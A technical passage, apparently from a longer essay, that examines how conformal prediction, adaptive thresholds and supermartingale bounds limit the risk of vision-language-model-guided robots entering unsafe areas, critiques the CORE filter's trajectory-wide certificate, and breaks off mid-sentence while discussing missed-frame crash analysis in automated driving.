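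Poor coverage did not always lead to collisions. In the later paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles with a coverage target of 90%. Calibrating once covered 66.8% of runs, recalibrating without an allowance covered 87.2%, and recalibrating with an allowance covered 99.8%. The robot avoided every obstacle under all three methods.

For a VLM, a useful κ may not exist. A slightly different route can leave the ladder half hidden behind a pallet instead of in full view, and the extractor's confidence can drop from 0.6 to zero as a result. The allowance would have to cover that drop even for a tiny change in the threshold, so the output would include every possible prohibition.

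## What a long-run average error rate says about one task

A robot can also recalibrate while it drives, by raising its threshold whenever it learns that it has missed something. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that searches unfamiliar homes for objects and has to keep a different distance from each type of furniture. The method does not need exchangeable data, so it can handle new rooms and changes in the robot's own behaviour. The trade-off is that its guarantee limits only the average error rate over a long run of steps.

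### A threshold that reacts to errors

The update rule comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The robot keeps a working error rate α_t and uses the (1 − α_t)-quantile of its past nonconformity scores as the threshold. Afterwards it finds out whether its output contained the truth, and sets

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target error rate and γ is the step size. CoSMO uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. A covered step then raises α_t by 0.005 and a miss lowers it by 0.045, so nine covered steps cancel one miss.

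| Step | α_t | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90th percentile of past scores | covered |
| 2 | 0.105 | 89.5th percentile | covered |
| 3 | 0.110 | 89th percentile | missed |
| 4 | 0.065 | 93.5th percentile | missed |
| 5 | 0.020 | 98th percentile | missed |
| 6 | −0.025 | infinite | certain to be covered |
| 7 | −0.020 | infinite | certain to be covered |

When α_t is negative, the output includes every possible label and cannot miss, so α_t rises. When α_t is above 1, the threshold is lower than any possible score, so the output is empty and certain to miss, and α_t falls. α_t therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

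The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T steps:

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(Tα − number of misses).

The left side is never much larger than 1 in size, so the number of misses stays within roughly 1/γ of Tα. Gibbs and Candès give the exact bound:

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ).

With CoSMO's settings and α_1 = 0.1, the right side is 19/T. The proof involves no probabilities, so the bound would hold even if an adversary chose every image.

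The bound limits the long-run error rate from below as well as above, which is undesirable for safety. Each covered step raises α_t and makes the robot less cautious. If the robot starts at α_1 = 0.1 and covers 181 steps in a row, α_t exceeds 1 and the next step has to be a miss.

### How CoSMO turns labels into distances

CoSMO divides the floor into 10 cm cells. A vision-language encoder converts the part of the image that shows a cell into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and does the same with labels such as "cabinet". A matching image and label should have similar embeddings, so a label's score is the distance between its embedding and the image's. Each cell gets the set of known labels with scores up to the threshold Q_t, and the planner keeps the robot away from the cell by the largest distance that any label in the set requires.

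When a map uses label probabilities, as Sundarsingh and colleagues' maps do, adding a label changes the probabilities of all the others, so the old threshold no longer gives the intended coverage. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of known labels from one to four, coverage with probability scores and a fixed threshold fell from 100% to 0%, while CoSMO's coverage stayed near 90%.

The robot needs correct sets for all the cells it could soon come too close to, which in the experiments means those within 0.6 m. CoSMO therefore gives each step a single score:

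S_t = the largest distance, over all nearby cells, between a cell's embedding and that of its true label.

S_t is at most Q_t exactly when every nearby cell's set contains its true label. Because S_t is a maximum over those cells, the permitted error does not have to be divided among them. This covers only one moment, unlike calibration on an episode's worst moment.

### Labels that arrive late

An expert, either a larger model or a person, supplies the true labels τ steps late. At step t the robot can therefore only compare the old score S_{t−τ} with its current threshold Q_t. The share of misses in these comparisons approaches α for any delay, by the same proof as before. But the robot's safety depends on S_t, the score of the place where it is now, and linking the two takes two more assumptions:

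- The score distribution changes slowly. From one step to the next, the probability that the score lies below any given value changes by at most Δ, which adds up to at most τΔ over the delay.
- Past errors reveal little about the next one. Knowing them changes the probability of a miss by at most ε.

The long-run average probability of a miss at the current position then differs from α by at most τΔ + ε. Wang and colleagues also show that the average probability of being too close to a hazard is at most α + τΔ + 2ε if the robot detects obstacles reliably and the planner always keeps the required distances. For example, if α is 10%, labels arrive five steps late (τ = 5), Δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, then this limit is 19%.

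They do not estimate Δ or ε. Since Δ has to hold at every step, a single doorway between two very different rooms can make it large. The proof also assumes that the threshold depends only on past errors, when it also depends on past scores. Correcting this would require ε to account for the information in past scores, which could make ε larger.

The guarantee begins only once the expert has named a hazard. The robot starts with an empty list of labels, so a cabinet's set cannot contain "cabinet" until the expert has pointed one out. If a cell's set is empty, CoSMO adds no clearance and only avoids driving into the object. A set can also be empty when the labels are known, if a run of covered steps has lowered the threshold too far.

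Wang and colleagues point out that using the largest clearance for cells with empty sets would make those cells safe without knowing their labels. In their tests, this did not consistently reduce collisions. At most 6.5% of the collisions happened before the robot had discovered the hazard's label, so the guarantee's late start explains few of them.

### Results in simulated homes and on a real robot

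The simulation uses 2,195 episodes in scanned buildings. In each episode, the robot must find several objects in turn while keeping clearances of 0.2 to 0.5 m from five types of furniture and fittings, such as tables and showers. If it comes closer than the required clearance, the episode ends immediately with a *semantic collision*.

| Method | Episodes with a semantic collision | Episodes with all targets reached |
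|---|---|---|
| Geometric map, no labels | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| CoSMO | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| CoSMO, all labels known from the start | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CoSMO, labels from an object detector | 10.5% | 16.5% |
| Largest clearance around every detected obstacle | 8.9% | 8.7% |

CoSMO has 61.6% fewer collisions than the geometric map, but about four fifths of this reduction comes from using labels, even without calibration. Calibration lowers the collision rate from 13.1% to 9.8%, but it also lowers the success rate from 18.4% to 13.8%. In three quarters of the episodes, CoSMO's robot neither collided nor reached all its targets. Enlarged obstacles often block doorways and corridors, and the robot got stuck in 44% of a subset of 330 episodes.

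Wang and colleagues also ran 30 trials with a four-legged robot in two indoor scenes. The most likely label was correct 58.06% of the time, while CoSMO's sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time, against a target of 90%. The robot had a semantic collision in five of the 30 trials, or 16.7%. With so few trials, the true collision rate could be from about 6% to 35%, but it need not match the 9% of labels that the sets missed.

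### Two sequences with the same average

Suppose the example robot used this method with α = 0.1, so that it had 12 uncovered queries per task on average. As with the per-query guarantee, this average leaves open how many tasks contain one:

| | Uncovered queries | Average error rate | Tasks with an uncovered query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | every tenth query, so 12 in each task | 10% | 10 of 10 |
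| Sequence B | none in nine tasks, all 120 in the tenth | 10% | 1 of 10 |

If every uncovered query led to an accident, the episode risk would be 100% in sequence A and 10% in sequence B.

The update rule can produce both sequences. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, α_t in sequence A rises by 0.0045 over nine covered queries and falls by the same amount when the tenth is a miss. In sequence B, α_t rises from 0.10 to 0.64 during the nine tasks without a miss, and the 120 misses in the tenth task bring it back to 0.10. Those misses could occur if the robot enters a room full of unfamiliar machinery where every score is high. Both sequences can repeat forever with an average miss rate of exactly 10%.

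A larger step size rules out sequence B, but it also prevents the misses from being concentrated in a few tasks. With γ = 0.05, α_t has a range of 1.05, so a task can contain at most 12 + 1.05/0.05 = 33 misses. If the robot carries α_t over from one task to the next, it still averages 12 misses per task in the long run, so at least 12/33 of its tasks, or 36%, must contain a miss.

The operators could set α to 0.05/120, as with the union bound. In the long run, at most 5% of tasks would then contain an uncovered query, whatever the data. But with γ = 0.05, the bound allows 21 uncovered queries on top of the 5 that this α allows per 100 tasks, so as many as 26 of the first 100 tasks could contain one.

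The robot would also hardly ever move. A miss lowers α_t by 0.05, and each covered query raises it by only 0.00002, so after one miss the threshold stays infinite for almost 2,400 queries, or 20 tasks. During that time, the output includes every possible prohibition. A step size of 0.0004 would avoid this, but the bound would then allow about 2,500 extra misses.

### Why CoSMO's collision rate is close to 10%

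CoSMO's target error rate is 10%, and 9.8% of its simulated episodes ended in a collision. The target applies to steps and the collision rate to episodes, so neither number follows from the other. Wang and colleagues' additional tests on 330 episodes show that they hardly move together:

| Permitted error rate per step | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| 80% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 9.4% |
| 40% | 10.0% |
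| 20% | 8.2% |

Each collision rate has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance. The collision rate varied far more with the surroundings, even with α fixed at 0.1. It fell to 4.8% when the hazards were five rarer categories, such as bathtubs and fireplaces, and was 7.5% and 23.0% in two individual buildings.

A miss does no harm if, for instance, the set contains a wrong label that requires at least as much distance. Collisions can also happen without a miss. Wrong labels could not affect the robot that kept the largest clearance from every detected obstacle, but it still collided in 8.9% of episodes. This suggests that most of CoSMO's collisions have other causes, such as obstacles the robot did not detect in time. If so, better calibration could prevent only a small share of them.

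### When conditions change

The strongest argument for adjusting the threshold online is that a fixed one can fail without anyone noticing. Gibbs and Candès compared a fixed error rate of 10% with the adaptive rule on predictions of how much stock prices fluctuate, measuring coverage over two-year windows. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed version failed to cover the fluctuations of Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90%. They examined 12 stocks and show four for which the fixed version clearly failed. They report that the adaptive version did well on all of them.

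Moving the example robot to another warehouse would be a comparable change, because a threshold calibrated in the old building would lose its guarantee. The adaptive rule raises the threshold as misses accumulate, provided someone keeps supplying correct labels. If the expert and the robot overlook the same wet floor, the rule counts the query as covered and lowers the threshold.

A good average also doesn't prove that the robot's individual outputs are sensible. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) note in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that one could reach 90% coverage by "cheating", outputting every label in 90% of rounds and none in the rest. They therefore require the target coverage separately for the rounds that use each threshold. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) accept the related criticism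 that their original rule may only be correcting past mistakes, with thresholds that swing between too low and too high. Their newer version runs several step sizes in parallel and favours those that have recently worked best.

Some of this swinging is unavoidable if the average has to stay very close to its target. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares online methods with an ideal predictor that misses each case with probability exactly α. Even with unchanging data, the ideal predictor's number of misses varies by chance. After a million steps with α = 0.1, its standard deviation is 300, while CoSMO's settings keep the number of misses within 19 of its expected value. To stay that close, the rule has to make misses more likely after a run with fewer than expected and less likely after a run with more.

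Gui and colleagues prove that this loses at most a constant factor if the permitted deviation of the average error rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T. With a constant step size, the permitted deviation shrinks like 1/T, and the probability of a miss at each step keeps fluctuating even if the environment doesn't change. Decreasing the step size over time makes the threshold fluctuate less but allows the average to deviate further.

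### Safety filters that use the same update

Several recent safety filters adjust themselves in this way, but none has a proof bounding the probability of any failure during an episode. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024), an early example, adds an adjustable term to the barrier condition and tightens the condition when predictions of other agents' movements turn out to be wrong. Its theorem bounds the average of a loss over time.

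*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses a neural network to estimate how safe the next action is. The next camera image gives an updated estimate, so the filter needs no expert to identify errors. When the estimate minus a calibrated margin is too low, a backup policy takes over. In one simulation, a car with a fixed margin spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states that the network rated as unsafe, compared with 20 for the adaptive filter at α = 0.1. The car with the adaptive filter also reached fewer goals on average, 0.80 compared with 1.16. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee soft and write that it applies over the whole deployment rather than within a single task.

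Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, object that the standard update reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They multiply err_t by 1 + βc, where c is the cost of the violation and β is a chosen weight. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05, β = 4 and c = 0.5, an error lowers the working error rate by 0.145 instead of 0.045. This helps the robot recover faster from a serious violation, but they still bound only the long-run average frequency and cost of violations.

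*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how a filter can fail if it only checks whether a network's estimates are consistent with one another. In the paper's simulation, a car drives onto a slippery patch that makes it 1.5 times as fast as in training. The error signal in Huriot and colleagues' filter stayed at zero for several steps because the network's estimates were still consistent, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead measure the error as the distance between the state their model predicted and the state inferred from the new image. Their filter assumes the worst state within a calibrated radius of the model's next prediction. On the slippery patch, the measured error rose sharply and the car steered away in time.

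Their theorem comes closest to a guarantee for one episode. They calibrate an upper limit on the radius using whole recorded trajectories, and prove that with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps in a new trajectory with an error larger than the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + γ)/(Tγ).

Here α_traj is the share of steps in which an error may exceed the upper limit. In the simulation of a robot arm, α is 0.2, α_traj is 0.1, γ is 0.05 and α_cal is 0.05. For a trajectory of 120 steps, the theorem then guarantees with 95% probability that errors exceed the radius in at most 44% of steps, or about 53 of them.

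No choice of settings can turn this bound into a limit on the probability of a single miss. The last term multiplied by T is always greater than 1, so the bound permits at least one miss however small α and α_traj are. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter's interventions can make new trajectories differ from the calibration data, which would invalidate even the bound on the share of steps.

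## A language-model safety filter with a guarantee for the whole trajectory

CORE, a safety filter that Ravichandran and colleagues presented in February 2026, comes with a theorem that bounds the probability that the robot enters an unsafe area at any point in its trajectory. A long-run average cannot bound this probability. CORE's design is also close to the example robot's. A VLM works out the constraints while the robot drives, without a map or a list of rules, and a barrier function enforces them.

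The VLM is a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. For each camera image, it identifies objects and surfaces and assigns each one of four spatial relations. A forklift gets "around" because its surroundings are dangerous, and a row of traffic cones gets "between" because the gaps between the cones are also off limits. A segmentation model then locates the identified objects in the image, and depth measurements are used to place the forbidden regions on a floor map. The VLM takes 4.4 seconds per image on average, and the mapping takes another 0.75 seconds.

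The proof uses a result about random processes that other researchers had already applied to barrier functions.

### Processes that cannot rise on average

A gambler who never borrows plays games that are fair or unfavourable to him. His wealth is a *nonnegative supermartingale*: it never falls below zero, and its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is at most its current value. For any such process W and any level λ > 0, *Ville's inequality* says that

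P(W ever exceeds λ) ≤ E[W_0]/λ.

A gambler who starts with €1 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever having more than €10, however long he plays and however he chooses his bets. If he stops as soon as he passes €10, his expected wealth when he stops is still at most €1. Because his wealth is never negative, that expectation is also at least €10 times his probability of passing €10, so the probability is at most 10%.

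The true probability can be much lower than the bound. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*. A player starts with 1 and plays a single round, ending with 4 with probability 10%, 1 with probability 30%, and nothing otherwise. Ville's inequality limits the probability of reaching 3 to one third, but the true probability is only 10%. The bound is loose because players lose money on average, winners end up with more than 3, and some players who never reach 3 still have money left.

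Markov's inequality gives the same limit for one fixed moment, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as its extension to all times simultaneously. The extension requires the supermartingale property. Suppose a machine draws a number every second, independently of earlier draws, and gets 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.1 at every moment, so Markov's inequality limits the probability of a 1 at any given moment to 10%. But the probability of at least one 1 in 44 draws is 99%. Ville's inequality does not apply because the sequence is not a supermartingale, since after a 0 the expected next value rises to 0.1.

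### From a barrier function to an exit probability

Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, used Ville's inequality for robots whose motion is subject to random disturbances. Such a robot can satisfy the barrier condition only on average:

E[h(x_{k+1}) | x_k] ≥ (1 − η) h(x_k).

They want the *K-step exit probability*, the probability that h becomes negative at some point within K steps. Ville's inequality limits how high a process climbs, so they turn h upside down. If h never exceeds some value M, the process

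W_k = M/(1 − η)^K − h(x_k)/(1 − η)^k

is nonnegative up to step K. It cannot rise on average, because dividing by (1 − η)^k cancels the shrinkage that the barrier condition permits. Whenever h is negative, W_k exceeds M/(1 − η)^K. Ville's inequality then gives

P(h < 0 within K steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − η)^K h(x_0)/M.

The 2023 paper proves a more general version that also covers the probability of leaving the safe set by more than a given amount. Cosner and colleagues explain that no useful version covers unlimited time if the disturbances are unbounded, because one will eventually push the robot out of the safe set in a single step.

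For the example robot, with η = 0.1, the bound is useless after a few seconds. Even if the robot starts at the largest possible h, the bound on the exit probability reaches 99.5% after 50 control steps, the time between two queries. Keeping the bound at 5% for all 6,000 steps would require η below 0.00001, so the robot could hardly approach anything.

The bound is this weak because it allows for the worst kind of randomness. Suppose a robot's h stays at M with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise drops to just below zero. This robot satisfies the condition up to a negligible error, and it stays safe for K steps with probability (1 − η)^K, which equals the bound. Real disturbances are seldom like that, and Cosner and colleagues found the bound quite conservative in simulation. When they simulated a four-legged robot walking along a path 7 m long and 1 m wide, the robot left the path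 less often and by a smaller distance with their controller, which allowed for the noise, than with an ordinary barrier filter.

*Freedman's inequality* excludes the worst kind of randomness. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, assume that h never falls more than d below its predicted value in one step, and that its variance per step is at most s². If h does not shrink on average, the exit probability is then at most

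(v/(λ + v))^(λ + v) · e^λ, with λ = h(x_0)/d and v = K s²/d².

Suppose the example robot waits half a metre outside a forbidden zone for 6,000 steps, while disturbances with a standard deviation of 2 mm and a maximum of 1 cm move it around. Freedman's inequality limits the probability of entering the zone to 0.8%. Ville's inequality gives a bound of 83% if h can be at most 3 m. Freedman's inequality doesn't require an upper limit on h, which is useful because the distance to an obstacle has no upper limit. Cosner and colleagues use it for a simulated two-legged robot walking around a round obstacle.

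However, it does not help when the margin is allowed to shrink. If the robot may use up a fraction η of its margin at each step, (1 − η)^K h(x_0) replaces h(x_0), and for η = 0.1 this bound also quickly approaches 100%.

Both papers assume that the robot knows its true state. Lin and Egerstedt (2026), in *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation*, derive a bound for a robot that only estimates its state, by requiring the expected barrier value minus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay high enough. But a hazard that the VLM has overlooked still has no barrier function h, so Ravichandran and colleagues apply Ville's inequality to a different quantity.

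### The distance to the nearest unnoticed hazard

Let r be the distance from the robot to the nearest unsafe region that is missing from its map. If the filter keeps the robot out of every region on the map, the robot is safe as long as r is positive. CORE's proof follows the quantity

c/(r + ℓ),

where c and ℓ are positive constants. It grows as the robot gets closer to the unnoticed hazard and equals c/ℓ on contact. Since c cancels out of every condition, it is easier to divide by c/ℓ and work with ℓ/(r + ℓ), which one might call the *closeness*. It is 1 on contact. For ℓ = 0.1 m, the value that Ravichandran and colleagues use, it is 0.024 at 4 m, 0.1 at 0.9 m and 0.5 at 10 cm.

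The robot does not know r, but it can look. Let m(r) be a lower limit on the probability that one look reveals a hazard at distance r. If looks are independent, k of them all miss it with probability at most (1 − m(r))^k. Looking without finding anything therefore makes it less likely that a hazard is near. If p(r) describes how likely each distance was beforehand, the expected closeness after k fruitless looks is

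∫ ℓ/(r + ℓ) · (1 − m(r))^k p(r) dr / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the nearest unnoticed hazard is equally likely to be 10 cm away or 8 m away, which is beyond the VLM's range, and each look has a 75% chance of revealing a hazard that is near. The expected closeness is 0.26 at first, 0.11 after one look that finds nothing, and 0.04 after two.

The theorem requires the robot to take enough looks at each moment to keep the expected closeness at or below δ − γ. Here δ is the permitted risk for the whole trajectory, and γ is the part of that risk reserved for scenes in which m(r) is wrong, for instance because the VLM never recognises a certain machine. Under this condition, the theorem bounds the probability that the robot ever enters an unsafe region by δ. The proof uses Ville's inequality to show that the closeness ever reaches 1 with probability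 at most δ − γ, then adds γ by the union bound.

### How CORE gets a certificate for 90%

Stopping at every step to take several looks would make the robot's motion jerky. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore turn the rule into a speed limit. They consider a robot driving straight at an unnoticed hazard from 4 m away at 0.35 m/s. The drive takes about 11 seconds, which at roughly 3 seconds per answer allows three looks, at 4 m, 2.7 m and 1.3 m.

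They set m(r) to about 0.75 within 4 m and to zero from 4 m outwards, so the first look does not count. The expected closeness then has three parts:

| What happens | Probability | Closeness | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at 2.7 m | 75% | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| Detection at 1.3 m | 18.75% | 0.070 | 0.013 |
| No detection | 6.25% | 1 | 0.063 |

The sum is about 0.10. Ravichandran and colleagues set γ to zero and report a certificate at δ = 0.1, which means the robot completes 90% of trajectories safely.

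Most of the sum is the probability that both useful looks miss, 0.25² = 6.25%. The other two contributions come from hazards that the robot did notice, and a smaller ℓ would make them arbitrarily small. For a single hazard, 6.25% is a good answer, and multiplying two probabilities gives it without Ville's inequality. According to the theorem, the limit also holds for a whole trajectory, on which the robot may approach many hazards.

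### A limit at every moment is not a limit for the whole drive

The observation rule keeps the expected closeness below δ − γ at each moment. By Markov's inequality, the probability of being in an unnoticed unsafe region at any one moment is then at most δ − γ. A bound at each moment does not limit the probability over the whole trajectory. The independent draws of 0 and 1 also have a constant average of 0.1, yet they are certain to reach 1 eventually. To bound the whole trajectory, Ville's inequality requires the expected next closeness, given what has happened so far, to be no higher than the current one.

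The proof shows that further observations from a fixed position lower the expected closeness, because they shift probability from near hazards to distant ones. It does not establish the supermartingale property for a moving robot. Instead, it treats keeping the expectation below a constant as though that enforced the property.

The property fails while the robot drives towards a hazard it hasn't noticed. The look at 4 m reveals nothing, so the closeness is certain to rise from 0.024 at 4 m to 0.036 at 2.7 m. At 1.3 m it is 0.070. The next look has a 25% chance of missing the hazard, in which case the robot drives into it and the closeness becomes 1. The expected next value is therefore at least 0.25, more than three times the current one.

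A row of hazards shows what this does to the theorem. Suppose the robot heads for one hazard after another, and each meets the conditions of the certificate. The robot fails to notice any given hazard in time with probability 6.25%, and the probability of entering at least one unsafe region is

- 6.25% after one hazard
- 12.1% after two
- 51% after eleven.

With two hazards, the probability of missing at least one already exceeds the certified 10%. No choice of c and ℓ can prevent this, because that probability approaches 100% as the row gets longer.

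Ravichandran and colleagues address part of the problem in a footnote. They say that their controllers satisfy the supermartingale property, but also that the controllers do not necessarily guarantee it while the closeness is below δ − γ. If the expectation is allowed to grow there, they argue, the process becomes an *e-process*, for which Ville's inequality also holds. With their values, δ − γ is 0.1, so the exception applies wherever the nearest unnoticed hazard is more than 0.9 m away, which is most of the robot's approach.

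An e-process can rise for a while, but De la Peña and colleagues define it as a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops it, even if the decision to stop depends on what has happened so far. Equivalently, as *Betting on Bets* (2026) puts it, some supermartingale that starts at 1 never falls below it. The random draws do not meet this condition, even after dividing them by their average of 0.1, because someone who stops at the first 1 ends up with 10. The closeness fails in the same way if one stops when the robot enters its first unnoticed region. A constant limit on its expectation at each fixed time therefore does not make the closeness an e-process.

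De la Peña and colleagues give a bound for a process that rises on average, which adds the expected increases before the crossing to the starting value. For N draws of 0 and 1, starting from 0, this sum is 1 − 0.9^N, which is exactly the probability of drawing at least one 1. A robot's sum likewise grows with every hazard it approaches.

The same confusion has occurred in other fields. Wu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares*, examines a widely used inequality for learning algorithms that gradually discount old data. The inequality holds at each fixed time, but its inventors claimed it for all times at once. Wu gives a simple example with normally distributed noise that violates the claimed bound with probability 1. The original proof fails because it uses a different supermartingale at each time, whereas Ville's inequality needs a single one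 for all times. Wu's correction uses the union bound to divide the permitted risk over time, so the corrected bound has to grow slowly.

A similar correction would work for CORE. If the robot approaches at most N hazards during a task and gets k useful, independent looks at each, then

P(entering an unnoticed region) ≤ N(1 − m)^k + γ.

With m = 0.75, γ = 0 and a permitted risk of 10%, one hazard requires two looks and ten hazards require four. The number of looks grows only with the logarithm of the number of hazards, N, so a correct guarantee need not slow the robot much. The example robot gets at least three looks at each hazard. If it had CORE's detection rate, it could head for at most three unnoticed hazards per task and stay within its permitted risk of 5%. With four looks, it could head for twelve. Its operators would have to know an upper limit on N, which CORE's theorem does not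 require.

### What an average detection rate leaves out

The detection probability m is an average detection rate, not a conformal bound. CORE does not widen the VLM's output to reach a chosen error rate. Ravichandran and colleagues tested the VLM on 100 images from their experimental set-up, and it identified 85% of the unsafe regions correctly. They lowered this to 75% to be cautious. If the 85% means 85 of 100 independent cases, the true rate is at least 75% with about 99% confidence.

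This is a reasonable allowance for chance, but it applies to an average over the scenes in those images. The formula (1 − m)^k requires the detection rate to hold for each kind of hazard, at each distance, and after earlier looks at the same hazard have failed.

Suppose the VLM detects forklifts in 95% of looks and wet floors in 55%, and the robot meets both equally often. Two independent looks both miss a forklift with probability 0.25% and a wet floor with probability 20%. Averaged over the two hazards, the probability is 10.3% instead of the 6.25% that the average detection rate of 75% suggests, even though the looks are independent.

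Repeated looks at the same hazard are unlikely to be independent, because the object and the lighting stay the same. In the extreme case, the VLM always misses the hazard in a quarter of the scenes and never misses it in the rest. The detection rate is still 75%, but further looks don't reduce the risk below 25%.

The share γ is meant for such scenes, but its value in the certificate is unclear. The main text gives γ a third of the permitted risk, while the appendix with the calculation sets it to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues say there that this assumption is not conservative, and that if failures are fully persistent, the method can certify only that 75% of trajectories are safe. If γ took a third of the permitted 10%, 6.7% would remain for ordinary misses, just above the 6.25% that two looks give. But the operators would then need evidence that persistent failures affect no more than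 one scene in 30, and the simulated tests took place in only three environments.

Which of the two VLMs that Ravichandran and colleagues tested is safer depends on whether errors are independent between looks. The smaller version of Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, got 67% of the unsafe regions right and took 2.2 seconds per image, compared with 4.1 seconds for the larger version. In the 11 seconds before the robot reaches the hazard, the smaller model can finish five looks and the larger one two. If errors are independent, the smaller model misses a hazard with probability 0.4% and the larger one with probability 2.3%, so the smaller model is safer despite its lower accuracy. If errors are fully persistent, the probabilities are 33% and 15%, and the larger model is safer. Ravichandran and colleagues leave the trade-off between speed and accuracy to future work.

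### Constraints that arrive too late

The certificate also assumes that a detection takes effect before the robot reaches the hazard. It uses a latency of about 3 seconds, but the measured times for the VLM and the mapping add up to about 5. At 0.35 m/s, the robot travels 1.8 m between taking an image and obeying the resulting constraint, so an image taken 1.3 m from the hazard is too late. If the robot takes a new image each time the VLM finishes the previous one, the images are 1.5 m apart, and only one or two are taken between 4 m and 1.8 m from the hazard. When there is only one, the probability of missing the hazard is 25% and the certificate fails.

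CORE also discards measurements less than 3 m from the robot, because near objects block the view, and beyond 7 m, because depth estimates become unreliable. If a hazard is visible from 7 m away, the robot has 4 m of travel in which to map it. If the hazard only comes into view at 4 m, for example round the end of a shelf, the robot has just 1 m, which it covers in under 3 seconds. A detection probability of 75% therefore has little meaning at distances below 3 m.

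Late constraints caused failures in the experiments. In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues gave the robot twelve tasks in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, and repeated each five times from random starting positions. In half of the tasks, the robot's controller steers straight for an unsafe area, such as a gap between cones or the space around a working forklift, and the filter has to keep the robot out. In the other half, the route is safe and the filter should not interfere. They also ran 30 trials with a four-legged robot in a laboratory.

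| Filter | Unsafe tasks, success | Safe tasks, success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, true constraints given in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
| Simulation, CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Simulation, rules written before the task | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Simulation, obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |
| Real robot, CORE | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Real robot, obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

These results are strong evidence that inferring constraints during the task helps. A language model that wrote its rules beforehand, without seeing the scene, prevented only 16.6% of the violations. CORE performed nearly as well as a filter that knew the true constraints.

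They are much weaker evidence for the certificate, although Ravichandran and colleagues cite the 93.3% as its empirical validation. That figure corresponds to 28 successes in 30 unsafe runs, and a less reliable robot could do at least that well by chance.

| True success rate | Probability of 28 or more successes in 30 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 41% |
| 85% | 15% |
| 80% | 4% |

The runs show with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 80%. Showing a rate of at least 90% with two failures would have taken 61 runs. Even these figures assume that the runs are independent, although they are six tasks repeated five times each.

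The runs also don't test the theorem's claim, because in each one the controller steers toward one prepared violation. If the robot headed for ten hazards in a row, with independent outcomes and a 93.3% success rate for each, the chance of at least one violation would be about 50%. On an ordinary delivery, the robot may head for no hazards and would then do much better. The 30 runs alone don't establish the violation rate in either case.

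The 86.6% success rate on the real robot corresponds to 13 of 15 unsafe tasks, which is below the certified 90% but well within the range of chance. Most failures on the real robot happened when CORE put a constraint in the wrong place or misidentified an object. The 85% detection rate does not include placement errors, because Ravichandran and colleagues measured it on the VLM's answers, before the system turned them into regions on the floor.

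In simulation, the VLM caused two of CORE's three failures. It initially omitted a constraint that it supplied in later answers, when the robot could no longer avoid the violation. In one hospital run, the robot was heading for a wet-floor sign that was visible in the image, but the VLM listed only a bin and a table and reported no hazards. The filter then enforced exactly the constraints it had received. In the other four runs of the same task, the VLM identified the sign in time.

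## When harm needs several misses in a row

A VLM that overlooks a wet-floor sign in one image may detect it in the next, and if the robot still has room to stop, the first mistake does no harm. The risk then depends on how often the VLM misses the same hazard in every image until the robot no longer has room to stop. Engineers have studied this most closely for automated driving, where a detector processes many images a second and missing an object in a single frame rarely causes a crash.

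### Fourteen missed frames before a stopped car

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for deriving a crash probability from a detector's error rate. An engineer lists the situations in which perception errors could cause a crash and works out which sequences of errors are long enough to cause one. The bound for each situation is the product of how often the situation occurs, how often such a sequence occurs in it, and how often the sequence ends in a crash.

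In Salay and colleagues' example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. A detector called PointPillars searches LiDAR data for vehicles ten times a second, and a tracker keeps a record of their positions. The tracker drops a vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames. Salay and colleagues calculated that the car must then fail to brake for at least 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, before a crash becomes unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55 during the approach. They count any 14 misses, consecutive or not, which is cautious because two separate runs of nine misses would be harmless.

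The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames, and Salay and colleagues use an upper limit of p = 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, then

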